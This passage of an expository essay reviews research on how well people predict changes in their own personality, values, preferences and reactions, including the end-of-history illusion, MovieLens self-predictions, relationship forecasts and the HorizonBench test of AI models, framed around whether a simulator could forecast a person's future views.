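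Maria may also foresee the change and not want it. Read and van Leeuwen give the example of Ulysses, who knew that he would want to follow the Sirens and took steps to stop himself. He had no projection bias, because he predicted his future desire correctly. Maria might likewise expect that at forty she will care less about animals, and still want a simulator to answer according to her current values.

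## Surveys of predicted and actual change in personality and values

Maria may not know whether she will care more or less about farm animals at forty, but she can still know that her view could change. Psychologists have tried to measure whether people expect enough change in themselves. The best-known claim is that people have an "end-of-history illusion", meaning that they expect to change less in the future than they have in the past. However, much of the evidence for this illusion would look the same if people were predicting their futures sensibly.

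### Ten years back and ten years ahead

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports six studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the largest study, 7,519 adults described their present personality on a short questionnaire. The researchers randomly assigned each person to fill it in again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they thought they would in ten years' time. They then measured how far apart each person's two sets of answers were, ignoring the direction of the change.

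They then compared the change people predicted with the change that people ten years older recalled. For example, 30-year-olds' predictions and 40-year-olds' memories both cover the years between thirty and forty. The predicted changes were smaller, by about the same amount at all ages.

Two more studies used the same design. In one, people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success, security and hedonism. In the other, they named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday, and said whether each had been the same ten years earlier or would be the same ten years later. The last column of the table gives the gap as a regression coefficient, where 0 means that people predicted as much change as others recalled.

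| What people judged | Participants | Gap between recalled and predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | 7,519 | 0.14 |
| Values | 2,717 | 0.46 |
| Preferences | 7,130 | 0.19 |

For values and preferences the gap was smaller among older people, but it was still there among those over fifty.

Quoidbach and colleagues also looked for a financial cost. They divided 170 people into two groups. They asked the first group how much they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years, and the second how much they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago in the coming week. The first group offered $129 on average and the second $80. The researchers conclude that people overpay for future chances to enjoy what they like now.

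Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, doubts that this comparison was fair. People looking back at an old favourite band may have disliked its later albums, or seen it so often that they don't need to go again. They couldn't have known these things ten years earlier, and these things have little to do with how well people foresee changes in themselves.

### Memory and measurement error

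Jarrett also points out that the studies contain no data on how much anyone really changed. If 40-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at 30, recalled change will exceed predicted change even when the predictions are right.

Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated this objection. They compared their results with MIDUS (Midlife in the United States), a long-running survey in which 3,808 adults described their personalities twice, about nine years apart. Because MIDUS used a different questionnaire, they compared intraclass correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores agree. A value of 1 means no change. The correlation was 0.52 for actual change in MIDUS, 0.51 for recalled change and 0.65 for predicted change. People seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little.

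But the MIDUS figure also includes measurement error, because its participants answered on two occasions years apart. The people who made predictions gave both sets of answers in one sitting, so the same mood would have influenced both. Suppose scores on the MIDUS questionnaire would correlate at only 0.8 between two occasions if nobody changed. Spearman's correction then gives 0.52 / 0.8 = 0.65, the same as the figure for predicted change. In that case, people would have predicted the right amount of change and exaggerated how much they had changed in the past. The 0.8 is only an illustration, and the correction is approximate for this kind of correlation, but a fairly ordinary amount of error could reverse the conclusion.

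The study of preferences is less open to the objection about memory, because people probably remember who their best friend was ten years ago more reliably than how extraverted they were. Jarrett notes that the researchers cite no data on how accurate such memories are, but it would be surprising if many people named someone who had never been their best friend.

### When "no change" is the best guess

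The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a different objection, which would apply even if everyone had a perfect memory. A person can expect to change a lot without knowing in which direction, and her best single guess may then be that she will stay the same. In Jarrett's example, someone who is equally likely to become shyer or more outgoing should predict that her extraversion score will stay the same.

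Suppose that, over a decade, changes in a person's score on a 100-point scale follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. If X is the change, then:

change implied by her best guess = |average of X| = 0

average size of the change = average of |X| = 10 × √(2/π) ≈ 8

Suppose everyone knows this distribution. People who look ahead predict their present score, so the researchers record a predicted change of 0. People who look back report the changes they actually went through, which average 8 points up or down. The researchers would find a large gap even though nobody had misjudged anything.

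The problem remains even when people expect a small change in one direction. If the average change were a gain of 3 points, the best guess would imply a change of 3, but the average size of the change would still be about 8. The two are equal only when all the possible changes go in the same direction.

Quoidbach and colleagues considered a similar possibility, that people might know they will change but feel unsure how. So they asked another 1,163 people how much they had "changed as a person" over the last ten years, or how much they would change over the next ten. People again predicted less change than others recalled. This is a reasonable reply, because someone can answer "a lot" without naming a direction. But some people may have pictured one particular future self and judged how different it seemed, in which case their answers still depended on predicting how they would change. The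 question also relies on a vague memory of having changed, so the first objection applies fully.

The objection also applies to yes/no predictions. If Maria thinks each of her five favourites has a 40% chance of changing, "the same" is the best answer for each. She will then predict no changes, although she expects two on average (5 × 0.4). Participants in the preference study answered on a four-point scale, from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which let them express some doubt. The researchers reduced these answers to "same" or "different" for their main analysis, which gave the coefficient of 0.19. According to their supplement, the coefficient was 0.06 with the full scale. This is still statistically significant, but accounting for people's uncertainty removes most of the gap.

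Uncertainty can't explain the concert result in the same way. If there is an equal chance that Maria will value a concert at $150 or at $30 in ten years, she should offer about $90 today, not $150, because a price can reflect the possibility of change even when a best guess can't. The concert study is therefore better suited to answering Ellenberg than the larger studies are, though it is small and Jarrett's criticisms of it still apply.

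### Following the same young adults

A more direct test is to record people's predictions and later compare them with the outcome. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed two groups of young Americans, 155 college students for a year and 203 graduating students for the four months around the end of college. At the start, participants rated their personality and values and predicted their later ratings. At the end, they rated themselves again and tried to recall their first ratings. The graduating students also took a general knowledge quiz both times.

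Averaged over all the measures, and ignoring direction, predicted change was 0.72 standard deviations smaller than actual change, and recalled change was 0.51 smaller. Predicted and recalled change differed by only 0.18, and that difference was all the 2013 studies could measure.

These results don't depend on comparing people of different ages, but measurement error could still produce much of the shortfall. As in the comparison with MIDUS, only actual change is measured across two sittings. The error from two sittings would make actual change look larger than both predicted and recalled change, which is the pattern found.

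The likely size of this effect depends on the questionnaire. Molouki and colleagues gave their personality measures to another 215 people twice, two weeks apart. The scores correlated at 0.795 on a five-question version and at 0.923 on a ten-question version. If nobody's personality changed in those two weeks and the errors follow a normal distribution, the average size of the apparent change, in standard deviations of the scores, is 2 × √((1 − r)/π), where r is the retest correlation.

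| Personality measure | Retest correlation | Average apparent change if nobody changes |
|---|---|---|
| Five questions | 0.795 | 0.51 standard deviations |
| Ten questions | 0.923 | 0.31 standard deviations |

The ten-question version was the only measure on which people did not generally underestimate change. This result fits the idea that unreliable measurement caused much of the underestimate on the other measures. It doesn't prove it, because the two versions also used different answer scales, and Molouki and colleagues say the discrepancy needs more investigation.

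The quiz shows the problem more clearly. Each time, participants answered ten factual questions, such as how many of the world's tallest buildings are in the United States. Someone with a 50% chance of getting each question right, who learns nothing between quizzes, will get scores that differ by about 1.8 on average. If she sensibly predicts no change in her score, she will seem to have underestimated how much she would change.

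### Too much optimism

Errors of this kind go in both directions, so they can't easily explain why people's predictions were too favourable on average. Molouki and colleagues counted increases in all five personality traits (the fifth was emotional stability) as improvements because a separate group had judged them desirable. In the first study, the average personality rating of 78 students fell by 12.25 points on a 100-point scale over the year, although they had predicted a gain of 3.62. The other 77 students had predicted a gain of 7.73 points and gained 13.07.

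Molouki and colleagues conclude that people specifically neglect the possibility of decline. Students who declined did make larger errors, averaging 15.87 points compared with 5.34 for those who improved, but this would happen even if every student had made the same mildly optimistic prediction. The average predicted gain was about 5.7 points. If every student had predicted that gain, the average errors would have been 17.9 points for those who declined and 7.4 for those who improved. The students who declined made slightly more cautious predictions than those who improved, so the predictions contained some information.

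The students' predictions were about as accurate as a forecast of no change. The published averages and confidence intervals imply an average squared error of about 289 for the students' predictions and 292 for the no-change forecast. The students were too optimistic by 5.3 points on average, and subtracting this excess would have reduced their error to about 261. A simulator that had learned this correction from a similar group could therefore have done slightly better than the students.

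### Life satisfaction over nine years

A year is short compared with the decade that the end-of-history illusion concerns. MIDUS covers longer periods, but its forecasts are of life satisfaction, not personality or values. Participants rated their current life, their life ten years earlier and the life they expected ten years later, each from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). *Realism and Illusion in Americans' Temporal Views of Their Life Satisfaction*, by Lachman, Röcke and colleagues, compared the answers of 3,793 people in the first two surveys, about nine years apart.

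| Age at second survey | Rating at first survey | Forecast made then | Rating at second survey | Past rating as recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32–44 | 7.70 | 8.76 | 7.62 | 6.81 |
| 45–54 | 7.60 | 8.41 | 7.67 | 7.06 |
| 55–64 | 7.82 | 8.35 | 8.00 | 7.51 |
| 65–74 | 8.19 | 8.18 | 8.21 | 8.13 |
| 75–84 | 8.46 | 7.94 | 8.18 | 8.35 |

The youngest group expected their life satisfaction rating to rise by about a point, but it barely moved. Looking back, they rated their earlier lives 6.81, though they had rated them 7.70 at the time, so their lives seemed to them to have improved about as much as they had hoped. They then predicted another rise, to 8.52. People who misremember the past this way get no sign that their forecasts failed, which may be why nine more years of experience corrected them so little. The result also shows that people can greatly exaggerate how much they have changed,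 at least in life satisfaction, as critics of the 2013 studies suspected.

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used the third MIDUS survey to check the forecasts that 2,390 people had made in the second. Regardless of direction, 37.7% had predicted the right amount of change, 26.4% too much and 35.9% too little. Because most people had predicted the right amount or too much, Harris and Busseri thought the results contradicted the illusion.

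Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson analysed the same survey in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020) and came to the opposite conclusion. Busseri and Harris replied in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020) that both results are correct. Life satisfaction changed by an average of 0.97 points in either direction, more than the 0.82 people had predicted, which fits the illusion. But when direction is taken into account, people in their thirties, forties and fifties had expected too much improvement, and those in their seventies too much decline. The older group's pessimism may look more mistaken than it was, because people who died or became too ill to answer are missing from the third survey.

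The dispute is about how much change people expected, not how accurate their forecasts were. People's forecasts correlated with their later ratings at 0.36, while their present ratings correlated with them at 0.52. Even the ratings from the first survey, about 18 years before the third, correlated more strongly than the forecasts, at 0.45. The averages, standard deviations and correlations that Harris and Busseri report imply the following errors.

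| Prediction of life satisfaction nine years later | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The person's own forecast | 3.3 |
| The sample's average present rating, for everyone | 2.4 |
| The person's present rating (no-change forecast) | 2.1 |
| The present rating, moved towards the average | 1.8 |

People predicted less change than occurred, but they would have been more accurate if they had predicted none, because the changes they expected were mostly not the ones that happened. This is an example in real data of Ellenberg's point that the most accurate forecasts can contain much less change than people go through.

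The last row moves each rating a little over 40% of the way towards the sample's average. This helps because an unusually high or low rating partly reflects a passing mood or a temporary situation. Once a predictor has the present rating, the person's own forecast adds little. Including it in the best straight-line prediction raises the share of variation explained from 27.0% to 27.4%. These adjustments were fitted to the same people whose answers they predict, but this should make little difference because there are so few adjustments and so many people.

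A simulator given only Maria's present satisfaction and the average for people like her could therefore predict her later satisfaction better than she could. This is partly because a single question about one's whole life is a noisy measure.

### Beliefs about people in general

Harris and Busseri suggest that people may see life satisfaction as easier to change than character, and a recent survey supports this. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change, on average, between the ages of 15 and 90. Respondents thought the five main personality traits change less than almost all the others, including income, health and life satisfaction.

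The researchers then estimated the actual changes from eight long-running surveys in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with 166,971 participants. Between the ages of 15 and 90, average extraversion falls by 0.78 standard deviations, conscientiousness rises by 0.48, and life satisfaction falls by 0.51. Personality therefore changes about as much as several things that people believe are more changeable.

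Averages over so many people are much better evidence of real change than the difference between one person's two ratings, because random errors largely cancel. Wright and colleagues also corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires, which made the estimated changes somewhat larger but didn't change their conclusions.

The 887 respondents were judging people in general, not themselves. Wright and colleagues argue that this should have made the respondents' answers more accurate, because people usually expect more change in others than in themselves. That may be right, but it can't be tested with the study's data. A rating of 5 on an 11-point scale also can't be converted into standard deviations, so the results show that people rank personality too low among things that change, but not how much change they expect.

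Average trends are also of little use for predicting how a particular person will change. In the first study by Molouki and colleagues, the average personality rating rose by only 0.3 points in a year, although the two halves of the sample moved by 12 or 13 points in opposite directions. Over a lifetime, conscientiousness rises by an average of about 0.06 standard deviations per decade. A simulator could add this trend to its prediction for Maria, but the adjustment would be tiny compared with the effect of whatever makes her differ from other people her age.

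### Moral and political values

Predictions about values are the most relevant to Maria's view of factory farming. The 2013 studies found their largest gap for values, and Molouki and colleagues found that young adults underestimated changes in their value ratings. Both results have the weaknesses already described, and Molouki and colleagues give retest figures only for personality, so it is hard to say how much of the apparent change in values was real.

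Optimism about one's values is also harder to define. Molouki and colleagues treated higher ratings of nine of the ten values as improvements because another group of people had said such increases would please them. But the list includes both tradition and stimulation, which conflict for many people. Someone whose ratings all fall by a point may care less about everything, or may just be giving lower ratings for the same level of concern.

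People expect their values to change in particular ways. Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, had 124 British students, nearly all of them women, rate how important various values were to them in the past, present and future. Those who rated concern for others, such as equality and helpfulness, expected it to matter more to them in future, and they expected the same of power, wealth and success. Foad and colleagues cite other research finding that these two groups of values normally move in opposite directions. If that holds for these students, many of them can't be right about both. But the study did not follow the students over time, and people can rate both groups of values higher while still changing which one they put first.

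A simulator could use this regularity to check a forecast. If Maria predicts that she will care much more about both equality and wealth, the simulator might reasonably predict a smaller rise in at least one of them, but it would need other evidence to determine which.

Even an accurate forecast of Maria's broad values might not show what she will think about factory farming, because new facts or arguments, like those in the California classes, could change her mind without changing her values. None of the studies in this section asked people to predict their own specific moral or political opinions, such as whether they would still support the same party, so applying the results to such opinions involves some guesswork.

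Asking people for probabilities would be a better test than asking for a best guess. A researcher could ask Maria and many others like her how likely they are to move by at least two points on the seven-point scale within ten years. If they say 20% on average and 45% of them move that far, they expected too little change, whatever they thought about its direction. This tests calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. The researcher should also have people answer the seven-point scale again after two weeks. If 15% of them move by two points in that time, much of the ten-year change may be noise. Researchers could score a simulator's probabilities the same way and compare them with Maria's.

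## Self-predictions compared with outside predictions

A self-prediction is easier to judge when someone else has predicted the same outcome. In the few studies that allow this comparison, people sometimes do better than the outsider and sometimes worse. Members of a film site predicted their own ratings more accurately than recommender systems did, but students predicted the future of their relationships less accurately than their roommates did.

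### Members against recommender systems

Between March 2023 and May 2024, the film site MovieLens showed members a film title on its homepage and asked whether they had seen the film. Those who hadn't could predict their rating, from half a star to five stars, and say how sure they were. Members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts but made 26,020 predictions. Chen and colleagues could score 551 of these, from 277 members who later rated the film. Half of those ratings came within 58 days of the prediction. The researchers left out ratings made less than a day after the prediction. Many of these came within half an hour, probably because the members had remembered that they had already seen the film.

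The researchers compared the guesses with predictions from MovieLens's own recommender and from three others they built using up to 33 million ratings, including everything the member had rated before making the guess. Matrix factorization describes each film and each member with 64 numbers and predicts a high rating when the two sets match. The item neighbourhood method bases its prediction on the member's ratings of the 20 most similar films. A combined model used all the other predictions, along with facts such as the film's age and genre, and learned how much weight to give each from other members' later ratings.

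| Predictor | Typical size of error (stars) | Correlation with later rating | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.61 | 0.69 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.72 | 0.59 | 66% |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.73 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.73 | 0.54 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own recommender | 0.84 | 0.34 | 56% |
| The film's average rating | 0.86 | 0.25 | 62% |

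The last column shows how often each predictor ranked two films in the right order, using pairs that a member later rated differently. Random guessing would be right half the time. Only 77 members had such pairs, and their lead over the three models the researchers built is small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the recommenders also predicted ratings that were too high on average, by half a star in the case of MovieLens's own. An outsider could easily correct this bias, but members were still more accurate after the researchers rescaled every predictor's estimates to fit the actual ratings. Members had a typical error of 0.64 stars, compared with 0.72 for the best model.

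Adding the member's guess to the combined model's inputs cut the model's average squared error by 26% and raised the share of variation it explained from 34% to 51%. Adding all the machine information to the member's guess and stated certainty cut the squared error by only about 7%, which is not statistically distinguishable from no improvement. So the study gives no clear evidence that anyone could predict better than the member, even if they knew the member's guess.

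Members probably did well because they knew things that weren't reflected in their ratings. Someone may have seen the trailer and found it dull, or have a friend who kept talking about the film. Members' lead over matrix factorization was larger for films that few people had rated. Among the third of films with the fewest ratings, members' guesses correlated at 0.65 with their later ratings, compared with 0.41 for matrix factorization.

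A simulator that had interviewed a member might learn some of these things, but the interview may not cover the film in question. Chen and colleagues did not test such a simulator, though they suggest recommenders built on language models as a next step. They did try replacing a member's guess about a film with summaries of that member's earlier guesses about other films, weighted toward similar ones, and found no detectable benefit. This suggests that asking Maria about the decision at hand may help a simulator of her more than collecting her forecasts about other things.

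### Films that people chose to watch

Members were far more likely to watch and rate films they expected to like. They later rated 10.2% of the films they had guessed they would give five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had guessed they would give one star. The 551 scored guesses are therefore unrepresentative of all the guesses members made. Every predictor was scored on the same films, but the selection could still have favoured one predictor over another.

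Chen and colleagues estimated each guess's chance of leading to a rating from the guess, the member's certainty, the recommenders' predictions, the film's popularity and other recorded facts. They then gave more weight to guesses that were less likely to lead to one, so a guess with a 2% chance counted as 50 guesses. With these weights, and with obscure films left out, the members' guesses correlated at 0.75 with their ratings. The correlation was 0.54 for the better of the two recommenders that the researchers had trained on ratings alone.

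This method can only correct for factors recorded in the data. Suppose a member predicts she would give a film four stars, hears from a friend that it is terrible, and never watches it. Her prediction may have been badly wrong, but it can't be checked because she never rates the film. Chen and colleagues note that assigning films to people would avoid this problem.

MovieLens also displays its predicted ratings across the site, and earlier research found that people's ratings move towards such numbers. If this affected only the later ratings and not the guesses, it would favour MovieLens's own recommender, which was the least accurate of the four. But a member who had seen the predicted rating might repeat it in both the guess and the later rating, which would make members look better at predicting their own ratings than they were.

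Members don't seem to have copied the displayed predictions much. Their guesses matched those predictions, rounded to the nearest half star, 14.9% of the time. Randomly pairing each member's guesses with predictions for that member's other films gave a match rate of 13.1%. For the 409 films that had not appeared in the member's recorded recommendation lists, the guesses correlated at 0.71 with the later ratings, slightly higher than in the full sample.

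The guess could also have influenced the rating, if members wanted to be consistent. To check this, the researchers looked at 238 films that members said they had not seen but had rated at least a month before, and typically about four years before. The guesses could not have influenced these old ratings, yet correlated with them at 0.67. However, someone who has forgotten watching a film may still have a vague sense of whether it was good, so this is weaker evidence that people can predict their reaction to something new.

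The recommenders did at least as well as the members on these films, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.73. Most of the films were old and popular, and the members were among the site's heaviest users, so the recommenders had plenty of data on both.

### A stranger's report of a date

People can predict their reaction to an experience more accurately from a stranger's report than from their own impressions. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) asked women students to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's profile and photograph, while others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him. According to Time, the other woman's report reduced the error of the predictions by 49%, yet 84% of the women still preferred the profile. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted their reaction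 to an evaluation by a peer, and the report again led to more accurate predictions.

In the MovieLens results, a film's average rating, which combines the reports of many strangers, predicted a member's rating much less accurately than the member did. This doesn't support Daniel Gilbert's broad conclusion, in the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), that someone else's enjoyment of an experience is a better guide to how much you'll enjoy it than any knowledge of the experience itself.

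The speed-dating experiment also didn't compare a woman's forecast with a stranger's, because both groups of women predicted their own enjoyment. The only difference was that one group saw the man's profile, which told them little, while the other saw a report from a woman who had met him. The experiment was small, too. Time mentions 33 women, but the main result covers 25, presumably because the first woman to meet each of the eight men had no earlier report to use. If one or two of the men were particularly charming or dull, almost any report from someone who had met them would have helped.

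The reports may also have affected the dates. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* explains that every woman saw both the profile and the report before her date, which kept the two groups' expectations similar when they met the man. But if a woman enjoyed her date more because she read that someone else had, her enjoyment would move closer to the report, and predictions based on the report would look more accurate than they should.

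People may benefit less from learning how others felt about an event if they also have the details needed to imagine it themselves. Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe predictions as improving when people learn only how others felt, without those details. Someone who has seen the photograph may ignore the report. A simulator wouldn't have to ignore it, provided it had learned how useful such reports usually are.

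### How much people's reactions differ

Chen and colleagues split a film rating into parts, which helps to explain why strangers' reports were useful for dates and much less useful for films:

rating = the film's general appeal + the member's generosity + the match between member and film + the noise of the occasion

Suppose these parts are unrelated, and let c be the share of the variation in ratings that comes from general appeal. A stranger's rating has only general appeal in common with Maria's, so the two correlate at c. Averaging many strangers' ratings removes the other parts, so the average correlates with Maria's rating at √c.

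| Share of variation from general appeal (c) | Correlation with one stranger's rating | Correlation with the average of many strangers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The film averages correlated at 0.25 with members' ratings, which implies a c of about 0.06, so a single stranger's rating would have been almost useless as a prediction. This estimate is rough because people choose which films to rate, but it shows that members' ratings had little in common. One reason is that 445 of the 551 films were among the hundred that the recommender had ranked highest for the member, so few would have been films that everybody dislikes.

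In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), Gilbert accepts that other people's reports are a poor guide when reactions vary widely, as they would if people were asked their favourite number. He thinks such cases are rare, and predicts that if two random people ranked every possible human experience from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99%.

Even if he is right, people mostly choose between experiences that are close together on the list. Nearly everyone would rank a holiday in Greece above a broken leg, but Maria is more likely to be choosing between Greece and Portugal, where the differences between her and other people matter more. A recommender can account for some of these differences by learning from people who share her tastes, and a simulator could do the same with reports from people who resemble her.

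### Roommates and parents

Outsiders have a clearer advantage in forecasts about relationships. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Predictions about Dating Relationships*, MacDonald and Ross (1999) asked students, their roommates and their parents to rate the quality of the student's relationship and predict how long it would last. The students were the most optimistic and confident, but their forecasts tended to be the least accurate. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists Explore Why Relationships Last* (1997) describes an early version of the research with 74 students, in which roommates made the best predictions and parents the second best.

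The students' ratings of their relationship's quality were better than their roommates' or parents' ratings at predicting whether it would survive the year. The students knew more about the relationship than either group but didn't use this knowledge well in their forecasts. MacDonald and Ross found that they focused mainly on the relationship's strengths.

Suppose 100 students are in relationships, and 60 of them are still with their partner a year later. Those 60 include 40 of the 50 students who were happiest with their relationship at the start, and 20 of the other 50. Every student had given their own relationship a 95% chance of lasting the year.

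| Prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Each student's own forecast (95%) | 0.36 |
| The base rate for everyone (60%) | 0.24 |
| 80% for the happier half, 40% for the others | 0.20 |

An outsider who knows only how often relationships like these survive (the base rate) predicts better than the students do. An outsider who also knows how happy each student is predicts better still, although that information comes from the students themselves. A simulator might therefore learn more by asking Maria how she and her partner get along than by asking whether they will stay together.

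People can know a base rate and still not apply it to themselves. Macmillan Learning describes a survey by Baker and Emery of 137 people applying for a marriage licence. They correctly estimated that about half of marriages end in divorce, but most put their own chance at zero. Some may have been expressing commitment rather than making a forecast, like the students who pledged to give up factory-farmed meat for a day. Even so, a simulator that treated their answers as forecasts would badly underestimate how many of them would divorce.

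Base rates have limits, however. In *Toward a Science of Relationship Forecasting*, Gordon, Thorson and colleagues write that it is still difficult to predict what will happen to a specific couple, even after decades of research on what makes relationships work on average.

### When the outsider has the advantage

The film and relationship studies differ in how much the person had at stake. A member who expects to dislike a film can say so without embarrassment and watch something else, while a student who expects a relationship to fail has to face an unpleasant conclusion about something important. The student's roommate can notice the couple's arguments without having to explain them away.

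The two outcomes also differ in how visible their causes are. A reaction to a film is largely private, but a roommate can see much of what makes a couple break up. Both differences fit Simine Vazire's 2010 model of self-knowledge. It predicts that people judge themselves better than others do on traits that are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety, and that others judge them better on traits people badly want to have, such as intelligence. The model covers present traits rather than future events, so it only suggests these explanations.

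Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a recommender system predicted which jokes people would find funny better than their friends and family did. They also cite an earlier experiment on MovieLens, in which members predicted another member's ratings from that person's profile. The recommender was more accurate on average, though some members did better. In both studies, people were predicting someone else's reactions, so they lacked the private impressions that helped members predict their own.

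### Preferences that change over several months

None of these studies tested how well people or outsiders predict gradual changes in everyday preferences. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected data that could be used to test this. Over 13 weeks, 160 people completed seven surveys in which they rated 52 preferences, such as spicy food, crowded places and taking risks. Each time, they also predicted their ratings in the remaining surveys.

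Li and colleagues do not report how accurate these forecasts were, but they have released the data. They suggest using the data to test for projection bias, which should make people predict less change than occurs. Ellenberg's objection about changes of unknown direction would apply to that test, so it would be better to test whether people's forecasts are more accurate than a forecast of no change. An outside predictor could then try to forecast the same ratings.

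Before each two-week interval, participants described a new experience they had planned and named six preferences it might affect. Li and colleagues found large changes after 17.5% of the 470 events they analysed, meaning that between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this may be noise. A comparable figure for plans that fell through would have helped to show how much, but they don't give one. The participants were also unusual, since almost all were under forty and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

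*HorizonBench* also includes a separate test of AI models, which uses 360 invented users rather than these 160 people. The 160 people's data only helped to set how often, and by how much, life events change the invented users' preferences. AI models wrote six months of conversations for each user. In one example, a woman who likes to discuss problems through probing questions becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice, but never says so. The model under test reads the conversations and picks which of five replies would suit her now. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

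The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Models could score below that rate because the researchers kept only questions that AI models had answered wrongly in all five other tests run without the full history. This filter removed questions with an obvious answer.

If a model's mistakes were spread evenly over the four wrong replies, 25% of them would be the outdated reply. All 25 models exceeded this, with an average of 29.2%. Most of the excess came from the questions that OpenAI's o3 generated, where the figure was 38.2%, compared with 25.7% and 24.6% for questions from the other two generators. The models did only slightly better on preferences that had stayed the same (27.9% correct) than on those that had changed (25.1%), so failing to notice change was only a small part of their difficulty.

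Results from two newer models show more clearly how hard it is to infer that a preference has changed. On 200 questions about changed preferences, GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0% when they read only the relevant conversations. The scores rose to 49.0% and 69.0% after the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference. Both models had therefore missed some changes that they could use once the user stated them. They still made many mistakes with the added sentence, so they must also have had trouble matching a known preference to the right reply.

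The correct answers are changes that an AI model judged plausible for an invented person. For 60 of the questions, Li and colleagues showed three annotators the user's old preference, the conversation about the life event and the five possible preferences, and the majority picked the intended answer 86.7% of the time. But plausible changes may be uncommon. In the real data, large changes followed fewer than one in five events, whereas 59% of the test's questions concern a preference that has changed. A simulator trained to do well on these questions might learn to predict more change than real people go through.

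## Whether people can foresee their views after reflection

Researchers can come closest to observing people's views after reflection by measuring how opinions change when people read an argument, see evidence or take part in an organised discussion. To test whether people foresee these changes, researchers would have to ask them beforehand how their opinions would change, then compare the answers with what happened. Such studies seem to be very rare, especially for moral and political opinions. Most of the evidence concerns related abilities, such as predicting how an argument will affect other people or noticing afterwards that one's own opinion has changed.

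### Opinion change after reading and discussion

Most people keep their opinion after a short period of reflection. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports that 30.1% of participants who reflected with an AI model's help changed their rating of a policy on a seven-point scale, compared with 23.0% of those who received fixed material and 17.4% of those who received neither. More than half of the changes in the AI group would probably have happened without the AI model.

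The average change in a group may not help much in predicting how one member will change. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three large deliberative polls, in which people answer a survey before and after an organised policy discussion. Participants changed positions relative to one another instead of all moving together, though the effects were moderate. The support that people expressed during the discussion strongly predicted changes of opinion, but this information was not available beforehand.

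### What people expect beforehand

Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky came close to a direct test in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992). They asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between job offers how likely they were to take each job. On average, the colleagues gave the job they favoured a 66% chance, but 23 of the 24 took it. Almost all of them had foreseen their choice, but they overestimated the chance that they would change their minds. The survey was small and informal, and some of the colleagues may have already decided. In a larger study by Vallone, Griffin and colleagues (1990), students predicting their own actions over the academic year were instead overconfident, with an average confidence of 78.7% and an accuracy of 69.1%.

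There is also a theoretical limit on how far people can foresee their response to new evidence. Suppose a computer picks one of two bags at random. Bag A contains 70% blue balls and 30% orange ones, and bag B the reverse. Before anyone sees a ball, the probability that the computer picked bag A is 50%. A blue ball should raise this to 70%, and an orange ball should lower it to 30%. Since both colours are equally likely, the average of the two later estimates equals the present one:

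0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

Someone who reasons correctly can therefore foresee that her estimate will move by 20 points, but not in which direction. Bas van Fraassen defended a general version of this idea, known as the reflection principle, in *Belief and the Will* (1984). If Maria expects a fair book on factory farming to convince her that the practice is wrong, she already has a reason to think so. This doesn't hold if she expects the book to mislead her.

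Before people see evidence, they seem to underestimate how far it should move them. In *Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024), some participants estimated the probability of bag A after seeing a ball, while others gave estimates for both colours before seeing one. The advance estimates were about a third further from the correct answers and stayed too close to 50%. Considering both colours removed the extra error when the bags were mirror images, as in the example above, but not otherwise. Participants had no attachment to either bag, so pride or partisanship can't explain the error. But they were calculating a probability rather than forecasting their own state of mind, and different people gave the advance and later estimates.

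People also underestimate how far evidence will move others who share their views. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* (Tohidi, Balietti et al., 2025) asked Americans how news articles about climate change would affect various readers. Climate sceptics predicted that the articles would make fellow sceptics more opposed to climate action, by 0.52 standard deviations. Then 935 sceptics read either one of 60 such articles or an unrelated one. The climate articles shifted their overall attitudes slightly the other way, by 0.07 standard deviations. Beliefs about climate change shifted by 0.23, while support for policies, planned actions and donations did not measurably change.

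The forecasters may have imagined sceptics who were more committed than the average participant, but even the strong sceptics' overall attitudes did not harden. The forecasters also failed to identify which articles would be most persuasive. This failure is much weaker evidence of poor foresight, because only about ten people read each article, too few to measure its effect accurately.

People may underestimate persuasion partly because they expect the other side to argue badly. In *The Zoom solution*, people who talked online with someone who disagreed with them found that person's arguments more logical than they had predicted. The comparison concerns their reactions to the conversation, so it doesn't show whether they also mispredicted how their own opinions would change.

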